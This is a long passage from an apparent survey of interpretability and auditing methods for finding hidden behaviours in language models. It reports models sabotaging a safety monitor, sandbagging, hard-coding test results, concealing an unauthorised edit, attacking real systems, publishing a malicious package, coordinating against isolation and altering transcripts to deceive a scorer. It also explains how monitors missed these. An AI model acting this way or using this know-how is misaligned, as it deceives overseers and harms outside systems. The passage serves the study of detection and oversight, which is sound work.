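In a harder test of this kind, Donnelly and colleagues, whose model writes a § symbol when it recognizes a test, asked an activation oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The best version of the oracle had a median AUC of 0.632 across four benchmarks, where guessing scores 0.5. Without the oracle's training, the same model reached 0.580 at best, so the training added little. They did not test NLAs.

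### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and that statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore look for themes and repeated statements when they read descriptions.

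*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. In one case, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

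These figures overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation. A plan to rhyme with "rabbit" or a guess that the user speaks Russian is the main kind of claim people use an NLA to find, but it would count as unsupported because it isn't in the text, even if the description were right about the activation. The singer's three names can't be explained this way.

The same descriptions contained a lot of real information. Given only a description, a language model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Training may reward a false detail if it helps the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation, as the name of the wrong king from the right dynasty can.

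Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about level during training. But when Lek and colleagues repeated the method on three open-weight models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved.

The proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, changes the reconstructor's task. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right, and a description narrows it to left or right. That is useful, but the average of left and right is zero, so the best single guess is no closer than before and the description gets no extra reward. Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and has it remove the noise. The description now helps, because it rules out up and down. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while slowing the growth of unsupported claims. It still rewards a description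 for predicting the activation, so a false claim that helps the prediction can still increase the reward.

### Reading the activation or rebuilding the text

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that came before it. An oracle trained to predict nearby tokens could use the activation to roughly reconstruct that text and then answer questions from the reconstruction, which researchers call text inversion. Any model that read the transcript could answer the same questions with far fewer resources.

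Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, found that text inversion could explain many apparent successes of the published oracles for Qwen3 models. In other cases, the oracles could have answered from general knowledge. Their answers were often too vague to disprove, and when the researchers pressed for details, the oracles confidently made them up.

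A fair test needs a fact that the model has learned but that isn't in the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced a test in which researchers fine-tune a model on biographies of fictional people and then give it only a name. Karvonen and colleagues report that LatentQA models barely beat chance on this test, and they built their own version. Their oracles for open-weight models named attributes such as a person's favourite food about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent without oracle training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the figure was 35 per cent. The oracles were therefore extracting information that wasn't in the text, but the fine-tuned open-weight models answered more than 80 per cent of such questions correctly when asked directly. An oracle is therefore useful mainly when the model might not answer honestly.

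NLAs have passed similar tests. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to twelve models fine-tuned to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions included the hidden word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions, although the verbalizers had been trained only on the original models. Reusing verbalizers matters in practice because training a new one for every fine-tuned copy would cost more than the audit.

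In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. Training the verbalizer further on such differences improved the results, including on models it had not been trained on.

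In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text inversion a less useful strategy during training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from that part's activations. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the oracle's score on the team's own tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The score rose to 0.435 when they also used activations from several layers, included more text written by the target model itself and inserted the activations more strongly. The new oracles gave less vague answers and made up less.

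Bauer and colleagues call the gains in ability marginal. The oracles they trained for narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. They also trained a model that received the text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as an oracle, though they ran this comparison only once and don't consider it strong evidence.

### Confident whether right or wrong

An investigator could tolerate frequent mistakes if the oracle reported less confidence in its wrong answers. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested this with 20 secret words and four oracles in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*. They asked each oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B answered "100" almost every time, and the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher ratings on average when it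 was wrong than when it was right.

Two other measures worked much better. The first is the share of answers that agree when an oracle is asked the same question 20 times. In two examples where the secret word was "blue", an oracle's stated confidence was 100 per cent for both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement was 75 per cent for the right answer and 10 per cent for the wrong one. The second measure, forced choice, gives the oracle a list of all 20 words and compares the probabilities it assigns to them. The AUC columns in the table show how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones.

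| Oracle for | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, agreement | AUC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Forced choice also more than doubled the accuracy of two oracles. When they answered freely, most of their wrong answers were general words such as "secret" or "password" rather than other secret words. The oracles had extracted more from the activations than their written answers showed. But someone looking for an unknown hidden objective can't write a list of options that is sure to contain it, so agreement is more realistic.

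Bauer and colleagues' oracle named the secret word correctly in 46.6 per cent of cases. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, but only 19.4 per cent of cases still had an answer. This filter also can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time.

### Concepts an oracle learns to leave out

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle did worse on a model if it had trained on that model's own activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each copy. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the exact hidden word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret recovered it 71 per cent of the time, and those trained on a copy with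 the same secret 35 per cent.

A linear probe could still find the hidden word in the oracle's own activations, but the later layers kept it out of the answer. When the researchers removed the oracle's additional training from layers 18 to 23, the word became more likely again. In a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracles tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the "moon" oracles did the reverse.

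This may be because the hidden word was present in every training example, whatever the question, so the oracle learned to treat it as background. If so, an auditor who trained an oracle on a model with a hidden flaw could miss that very flaw. Training the oracle on an earlier version of the model might avoid this, but only if that version didn't already have the flaw. The effect may not be universal, since Bersia and Gaintseva studied only one model family and five words. Anthropic has also initialized an NLA from a deliberately misaligned model and still found references to the model's hidden motive in the NLA's output.

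### Does a description explain anything?

A verbalizer's description isn't a mechanistic explanation, because it doesn't identify the internal parts or causal steps behind a behaviour. The verbalizer is itself a full language model, so nobody can tell which of an activation's thousands of numbers led to a particular phrase. It may also have added its own inference. With a linear probe, anyone can see how much each number contributed to the score, even if the reason is unclear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this limitation and call the verbalizer a black box. Karvonen and colleagues say that using oracles means giving up mechanistic understanding in exchange for a simple interface.

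Accurate reconstruction doesn't solve this problem. Šekrst and Geld argue that it shows only that a description is enough to identify the activation, much as a postcode identifies a street without describing it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) sets a stricter test, which checks separately whether each claim in a description is true of the activation and grounded in it. The paper's definition of faithfulness leaves out what the model does with the activation next, so a description could pass the test without explaining that.

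Editing a description and steering the model with the difference comes closer to a mechanistic test. If changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description changes the model's rhyme, the description's claim about the planned rhyme has much the same support as a probe's direction that passes a steering test. But this tests only one of the description's many claims, at one token and one layer. It also doesn't show how the plan arose or how later layers used it.

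In another case from the audit of Opus 4.6, the researchers used NLA descriptions to make a good guess about what the model was doing, then used an attribution graph to find steps they could test. They asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and was using that instead of the tool's result. In the attribution graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the question and later outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's output.

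Verbalizers might find things that a probe or an SAE would miss, such as information that no single direction in the activations captures. But a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it.

NLAs require a lot of computation, which limits their use. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, which agents often produce. Investigators therefore have to choose which tokens to examine, and many details in the descriptions they read are wrong.

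## AI agents that investigate other models

Since 2023, researchers have handed more and more of their interpretability work to language models. The models began by labelling single neurons and now run whole investigations.

### Labelling neurons by prediction

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller OpenAI model. An explainer model receives passages of text with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A simulator, also a language model, receives only the description and a passage, and predicts the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

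Suppose a neuron's real activations on "The rent is due Friday" are 0, 2, 0, 10 and 8. Given the description "deadlines", a simulator might predict 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.97 with the real activations. Given "days of the week", it might predict 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, which has a correlation of only 0.48. Because a wrong description leads to wrong predictions, nobody has to judge whether a description sounds right.

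The first results were poor. OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons, but only about one in 300 scored 0.8 or more. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6 per cent of neurons that GPT-4 had supposedly explained best. These neurons were active in only 64 per cent of the cases their descriptions predicted, and the descriptions missed half of the cases in which the neurons were active. Interventions on the neurons produced no evidence that they causally affected how the model handled the concepts described.

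Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce improved on this in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024) by generating many descriptions of each neuron and keeping the one with the highest score. For one neuron, a description about technical terms and official documents scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. They described all 458,752 neurons of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for about 4.6 cents each, or roughly $21,000 in total.

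The automated neuron descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. The comparison gives the automated method an advantage, because it had picked the best of 25 candidates using the same kind of score. Most of the passages used to choose a description were ones on which the neuron was especially active, so the description might not cover weaker activations. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour depended on those weaker activations.

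Labelling SAE features has also become cheap. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that an open-weight model could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

A correct label may still leave out what a feature does, since the usual score tests only whether the label describes what activates the feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo et al. (2025) also scored descriptions of what changes when someone intervenes on a feature. These descriptions explained some features that the usual methods could not. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues against giving each neuron a single description, because a neuron that responds to several patterns then gets a vague label that fits none of them well.

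### A game with a known answer

An auditor with millions of correct labels would still have to work out whether the model has a hidden goal. To test whether anyone can do this, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) and ran an "auditing game", in which they gave the model to four teams of researchers who didn't know its goal.

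The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose training Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Noticing chocolate in odd recipes was not enough for an auditor to win. The auditor had to discover that the model was exploiting errors it had been trained to attribute to reward models.

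Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams succeeded. The training data seems to have mattered more than the model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in earlier work on this game depended crucially on access to the training data, where an auditor could come across the fictional study.

Interpretability tools helped, but partly by finding those documents. When Anthropic later gave the game to AI agents, they could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data didn't include the fictional documents. The first SAE may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

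### From a suspicion to a report

An AI agent can play the same auditing game many times without remembering the answer, which a person can't do, so researchers can measure how much a tool helps by comparing the agent's results with and without it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, introduced three such agents, which the company has also used in real audits.

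The agent that played the game, called the investigator, is a language model that can chat with the target, search its training data and look at its SAE features. It forms a hypothesis, calls a tool to test it, reads the result, then follows up or tries something else. In one run, the features suggested that the target recommended bottled water too often, and the agent questioned the target and found that it did. At the end, the agent writes a report that names the behaviours it found and proposes causes for them.

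A single investigator won 13 per cent of the time and often stuck to an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. If runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 75 per cent of the time, but the agent combining them would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Anthropic had used this game while developing the investigator, so the success rates may be too optimistic.

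The other two agents had narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher specified, and in 88 per cent of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model to provoke worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### Winning without the training data

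A real model can develop a flaw that no specific piece of data caused, so an auditor might not find any incriminating documents. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) they had trained only on general text.

In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and ran the NLA on the model's response. In some of the resulting descriptions, the chocolate was an instance of "known reward model biases", so the agent could report why the model added chocolate as well as the fact that it did. Anthropic says agents with an NLA won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

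NLAs also raised the success rate when agents could search all the training data, but they didn't help when agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the fictional study. Agents limited to that text often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the data, which tended to assume that the problem came from later training and to search there. SAEs trained on general text didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. Their features picked out individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of a reward-model bias.

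The comparison between agents with and without NLAs is good evidence that the model's activations contained the motive. It is less clear how well NLAs would work on other models. The NLA started as a copy of the target model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the fictional study. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, but one trained on a later layer did not, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from internals, which the old rules had undervalued. Even with these advantages, agents with an NLA and no training data failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The 2025 investigator's 13 per cent isn't a fair comparison, because it used a different model and different software.

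### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

Researchers need more than one target model to find out which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, for example, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of the models not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others.

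The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write 25,000 tokens per investigation and then had to make ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. It always had ordinary chat, and the researchers added one tool at a time. Three black-box tools changed how the target produced text:

- text completion, in which the target continues a passage outside the chat format;
- user sampling, in which it writes the user's next message;
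- prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the target's reply.

In the "assisted" versions of these tools, another language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results to the auditor.

| Auditor's tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
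| Chat and an unassisted version of one of these tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools never matched the best black-box ones. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

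Some gains were much larger than the averages. In the easiest group, one model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The auditor found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with SAE features, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 each with assisted text completion and prefilling.

The auditor often had a useful tool and didn't benefit from it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the auditor never used it. In another case, the model being audited faked solutions by hard-coding the expected test results. SAE features gave a good clue by pointing to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty made some models confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditor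 wasted time on these false confessions. A more capable auditor might make fewer of these mistakes, which could change the ranking of tools.

### Ten ways to catch a model underperforming

The behaviours in *AuditBench* appear in a model's answers if the auditor asks the right question. But a model that sandbags, or underperforms on purpose, can give answers that look just like a weaker model's. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this case at UK AISI in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, with human auditors who used some AI tools.

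A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, had learned to imitate a much smaller model unless the prompt contained a kind of password. Cedar did this on many tasks, but Oak did it only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, though the red team had given two of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

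The blue team spent 160 hours investigating the models without being allowed to train them, and classified only Oak correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and considered Cedar the only one fit to deploy. In a second phase it could train the models, which helped it catch Cedar and clear one harmless model. But it changed its mind about Oak, so it ended with two of the five right. The table includes methods that the researchers tried only after the game, when they knew the answers.

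| Method | Access | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts, with AI help | Black-box | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and raised false alarms |
| Prompts meant to improve performance | Black-box | Harmless models often improved as much as sandbaggers |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Black-box | Sandbaggers revealed no more than harmless models |
| Deception probes | White-box | Flagged Cedar, but also reacted to double negatives |
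| Sandbagging probes (after the game) | White-box | About as useful as deception probes |
| Adding noise to activations (after the game) | White-box | Ambiguous, with false alarms |
| SAEs (after the game) | White-box | Found some suspicious features, perhaps not enough to win |
| Training on one correct answer from the same task | Training | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but also improved some harmless models |
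| Training on a different task | Training | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Training | Had no effect on sandbagging |

Training on the same task would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team ran out of time to try it. The method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because it can also raise a harmless model's score, as it did by 10 points on a science test. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that the method may not suit open-ended tasks, where perfect answers to train on are hard to write, and that outside evaluators often aren't allowed to train a model.

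White-box probes did better than black-box methods in this game, the reverse of the result in *AuditBench*. One likely reason is that the red team had trained Cedar to make its text uninformative. The blue team's probes had correctly singled out Cedar, and the team might have done better by relying on them, but it wasn't sure what they were detecting.

### A convincing report about a harmless model

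One of the blue team's AI tools reported "strong evidence of sandbagging" in Baobab, a harmless model. Baobab had scored 49.9 per cent on the science test, and the tool suggested that it had aimed for almost exactly half to look neither weak nor strong. The tool also correctly pointed out nonsensical arithmetic in the wrong answers, but harmless models make such mistakes too.

People on the blue team made the same kind of error with another harmless model, Yew. It was a copy of the small model they were using as a trusted comparison, but with extra layers that did nothing. They expected a larger model to perform better, so they became 95 per cent confident that Yew was sandbagging.

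Researchers can measure how often an auditor accuses harmless models only if they include such models in the test, as UK AISI did. *AuditBench* doesn't measure this, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour and a successful run can include nine wrong guesses. It measures how often an auditor finds a real flaw.

### What people found in the transcripts

An agent's summary can also leave out evidence the agent has already found. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a short version of Anthropic's audits on two benign models and three trained to sabotage the company. The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing. For example, when asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one stopped the monitor from checking for deception and said the problem was solved.

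An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, along with scores and a summary for each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models, and got all of them right. The agent's summary report and average scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The two benign models also behaved erratically, so the other two saboteurs' average scores didn't stand out.

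The researcher found the missing evidence by reading the transcripts scored highest for sabotage or bizarre behaviour. A person can therefore add a lot without reading everything, provided the agent passes on the original transcripts and scores them sensibly. This would be much harder with a model that hid its sabotage. The researcher missed some evidence even though these models sabotaged openly. One model continued the opening words "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to put security holes in Anthropic's code.

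### When the inspector resembles the target

An AI auditor might overlook a flaw because it has the same flaw, or because it learned in training to regard the behaviour as normal. This is especially concerning when one company makes both the auditor and the target. In the study with NLAs, the auditor, the target and the model that graded the reports were all versions of Claude.

There is little direct evidence of how often such shared blind spots occur. The closest evidence is that activation oracles were worse at finding a hidden word if they had trained on a model with the same secret. Treutlein and colleagues also recorded a more ordinary failure, in which a benign model that had not been trained to deceive anyone gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor.

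Asking a second, similar model to read the same transcripts would add little protection, as with a second probe. A different kind of evidence is more useful, such as the faulty training examples that explained why Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages. People can also check the grader. In the NLA study, two of the researchers graded 22 audit reports by hand and adjusted the grading rules until the AI grader agreed with them, though this would not correct a mistake that both they and the grader made.

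### Planted flaws and natural ones

Tests with known answers depend on flaws that researchers planted, and the way they plant a flaw can make it easier to find. In *AuditBench*, assisted text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on the easiest models. Those models had learned their behaviour from documents, and text completion tends to produce document-like text, so the tool may partly have been recovering the training material. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training not to confess, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is more like a future model with a real flaw. They warn that flaws planted by such brief, narrow training may leave clearer traces than flaws that develop gradually.

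The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Cedar and Oak underperformed automatically because the red team had trained them to. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might have to think about when and how to do it, and a monitor could read that reasoning if the model wrote it down. Such a model might also resist the training that easily restored Cedar's performance. UK AISI searched its past tests of many models for overt signs of sandbagging and found none, so it had no natural case on which to try its methods.

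## Which method serves which stage of safety work

An auditor of a real model can't check findings against a known answer and may be looking for a flaw that doesn't exist. Developers and outside evaluators still have to decide whether a model is fit for release, monitor it during training and use, and investigate when something goes wrong. Cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of which methods help with each job.

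### Before release: Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it in honeypot scenarios, which give a model a tempting opportunity to do harm. One was a series of emails designed to lead the model into blackmail. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent. But in some tests the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and a model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently with real users.

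Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the company's researchers used white-box methods to compare the model's internal representations at different points in training. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger, and that they became active when the model read the blackmail emails.

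The researchers then needed vectors that represented the suspicion. Some came from SAE features. Others came from contrasting prompts, such as one that introduces a scenario as fiction and one that introduces it as real, according to Hua, an outside researcher who was working on a similar project. They subtracted such a vector from the activations while the model worked through the scenarios:

new activation = activation − strength × awareness vector

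The model now mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Subtracting one vector raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0 to about 8 per cent.

The original 0 per cent was therefore partly due to something the researchers had just removed, probably the model's suspicion. A direction in the activations and an intervention were enough to cast doubt on an apparently perfect safety result. The researchers did not need a full circuit showing how the emails caused that suspicion or how it led to better behaviour.

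The experiment could show that Anthropic's test result was fragile, but the 8 per cent is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. It could be too low, because subtracting one vector may leave some of the model's suspicion in place. It could also be too high, because a feature labelled "rationalism and AI safety" may help the model avoid harm as well as register a test. If so, subtracting it would make even an unsuspecting model less careful. The honeypots are also unusual situations.

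### Internals in later system cards

Anthropic has kept using model internals in its audits. The June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. The model also wrote significantly more often than its predecessors about being tested. Anthropic had so far found only modest effects on behaviour but considered the trend worth watching.

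Researchers have also used a model's internals to judge its explanation of a particular action. In testing, Claude Mythos Preview once inserted code that gave it permission to edit something it shouldn't have had access to, then removed the code and described the removal as innocent tidying. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time, and that an activation verbalizer described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic emphasised that such cover-ups were extremely rare.

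Someone reading the log could have found both the inserted code and its removal. The model's internals helped with the harder question of which explanation to believe. Two tools supported the same explanation, though both relied on the same model's activations. A concealment feature can also be active because a model recognises that an action looks like concealment.

Anthropic's audits have also missed serious problems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to be in simulations, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The company writes that its testing before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and mixed signs of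 simulation with signs of reality.

Better interpretability tools alone would not have filled that gap. A model computes activations only for the inputs it receives, so an auditor who never tests a situation has no activations from it to read. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its tests.

### During training and use

A monitor has to keep up with everything a model does, so running costs and delay matter much more than in an audit. The table compares the main options, using figures from earlier sections where available.

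| | Text monitor | Probe | Activation verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whatever the model writes or does, over a whole run | One chosen property, at every token | Any topic, but only at the tokens someone selects |
| Delay | Short if it checks each action, hours if it waits for a finished log | Almost none | Long, since it writes about 500 tokens per activation |
| Cost | A second language model's reading time | Under a ten-thousandth of a language-model monitor, by Google's estimate | About 25,000 tokens of writing to describe 50 tokens |
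| Typical error | Misses what the text omits or explains away | Flags harmless look-alikes and misses unfamiliar cases | Invents details |
| Status | In routine use | In routine use, mainly against misuse | Experimental as a monitor |

Companies increasingly combine the first two, as OpenAI does in its layered system. Anthropic uses verbalizers in audits and investigations, where researchers can choose the tokens and compare the descriptions with other evidence.

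Text monitors can also work on old records. In July 2026, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, and it found three of the four incidents. The fourth, from January, was in one of the transcripts the search missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. To run a probe over the same records, Anthropic would have needed either saved activations or the computing time to rerun every transcript through the right model.

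Searching old records can't prevent harm. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The host site took it down within the hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. The runs in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a monitor that read only finished logs would have run far too late to prevent the harm.

Anthropic tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth:

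- its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this kind of behaviour reliably;
- the classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks would have blocked all three;
- the classifiers that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two;
- new monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards would have caught two and missed the one involving Mythos 5.

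That miss is the most informative result because the monitor could read the model's reasoning and still failed to flag the attack. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Showing a monitor more of the model's reasoning usually helps, but here the reasoning was wrong in a way that excused the action. A stricter monitor could flag any attack on a system outside the task, whether or not the system seems real. It would not depend on the model's judgement of its surroundings, but it would raise more false alarms in tests that really are simulated. The successes should also be treated with some caution, because Anthropic already knew what had happened when it ran these checks.

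During training, text monitors can find reward hacking as it develops, provided the developer doesn't use their outputs in the reward. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers compared the model's internals at different points in training and found that test-related features were growing. Developers could in principle also look for such a change before it affects behaviour.

### After an incident: OpenAI and Hugging Face

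In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the report by two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research who went to OpenAI to find out why.

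The investigators spent six days on the premises over three visits. They had two main sources, both text. One was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and the other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a model known only as OpenAI's "highly-persistent internal model". Outsiders have no copy of the internal model, so they could have studied its activations only if OpenAI had run the transcripts through it again and shared the results.

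Activations might not have helped much with the main questions. The agents coordinated through messages, so no single network contained the plan. METR could reconstruct from the text how the projects developed, and estimate that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. It concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify improper solutions, but as far as METR knows, it did not. Agents joined the attack after recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

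Reading this much text has its own problems. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a project phase, when it was the name of an agent.

The evidence could also be wrong. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had altered some parts so that it appeared to have run a different command from the real one. METR found only small-scale alterations, but a monitor that relied on those transcripts would have had false evidence. An independent record, such as the logs of the system that received the command, is a better check than a second reading of the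 same transcript.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The attack took place during internal testing, and OpenAI plans to extend chain-of-thought monitoring to see its research systems better. If OpenAI is right, the monitoring technology was good enough, and the failure was not using it in internal testing. METR did not check OpenAI's claim about the guardrails because confirming the company's report was outside the scope of its investigation.

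### What activations added at Anthropic

Anthropic could use a wider range of methods on its own four incidents because it had the weights. It also had to correct a mistake from July, when it said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic regretted making such a strong claim based only on what Claude had written.

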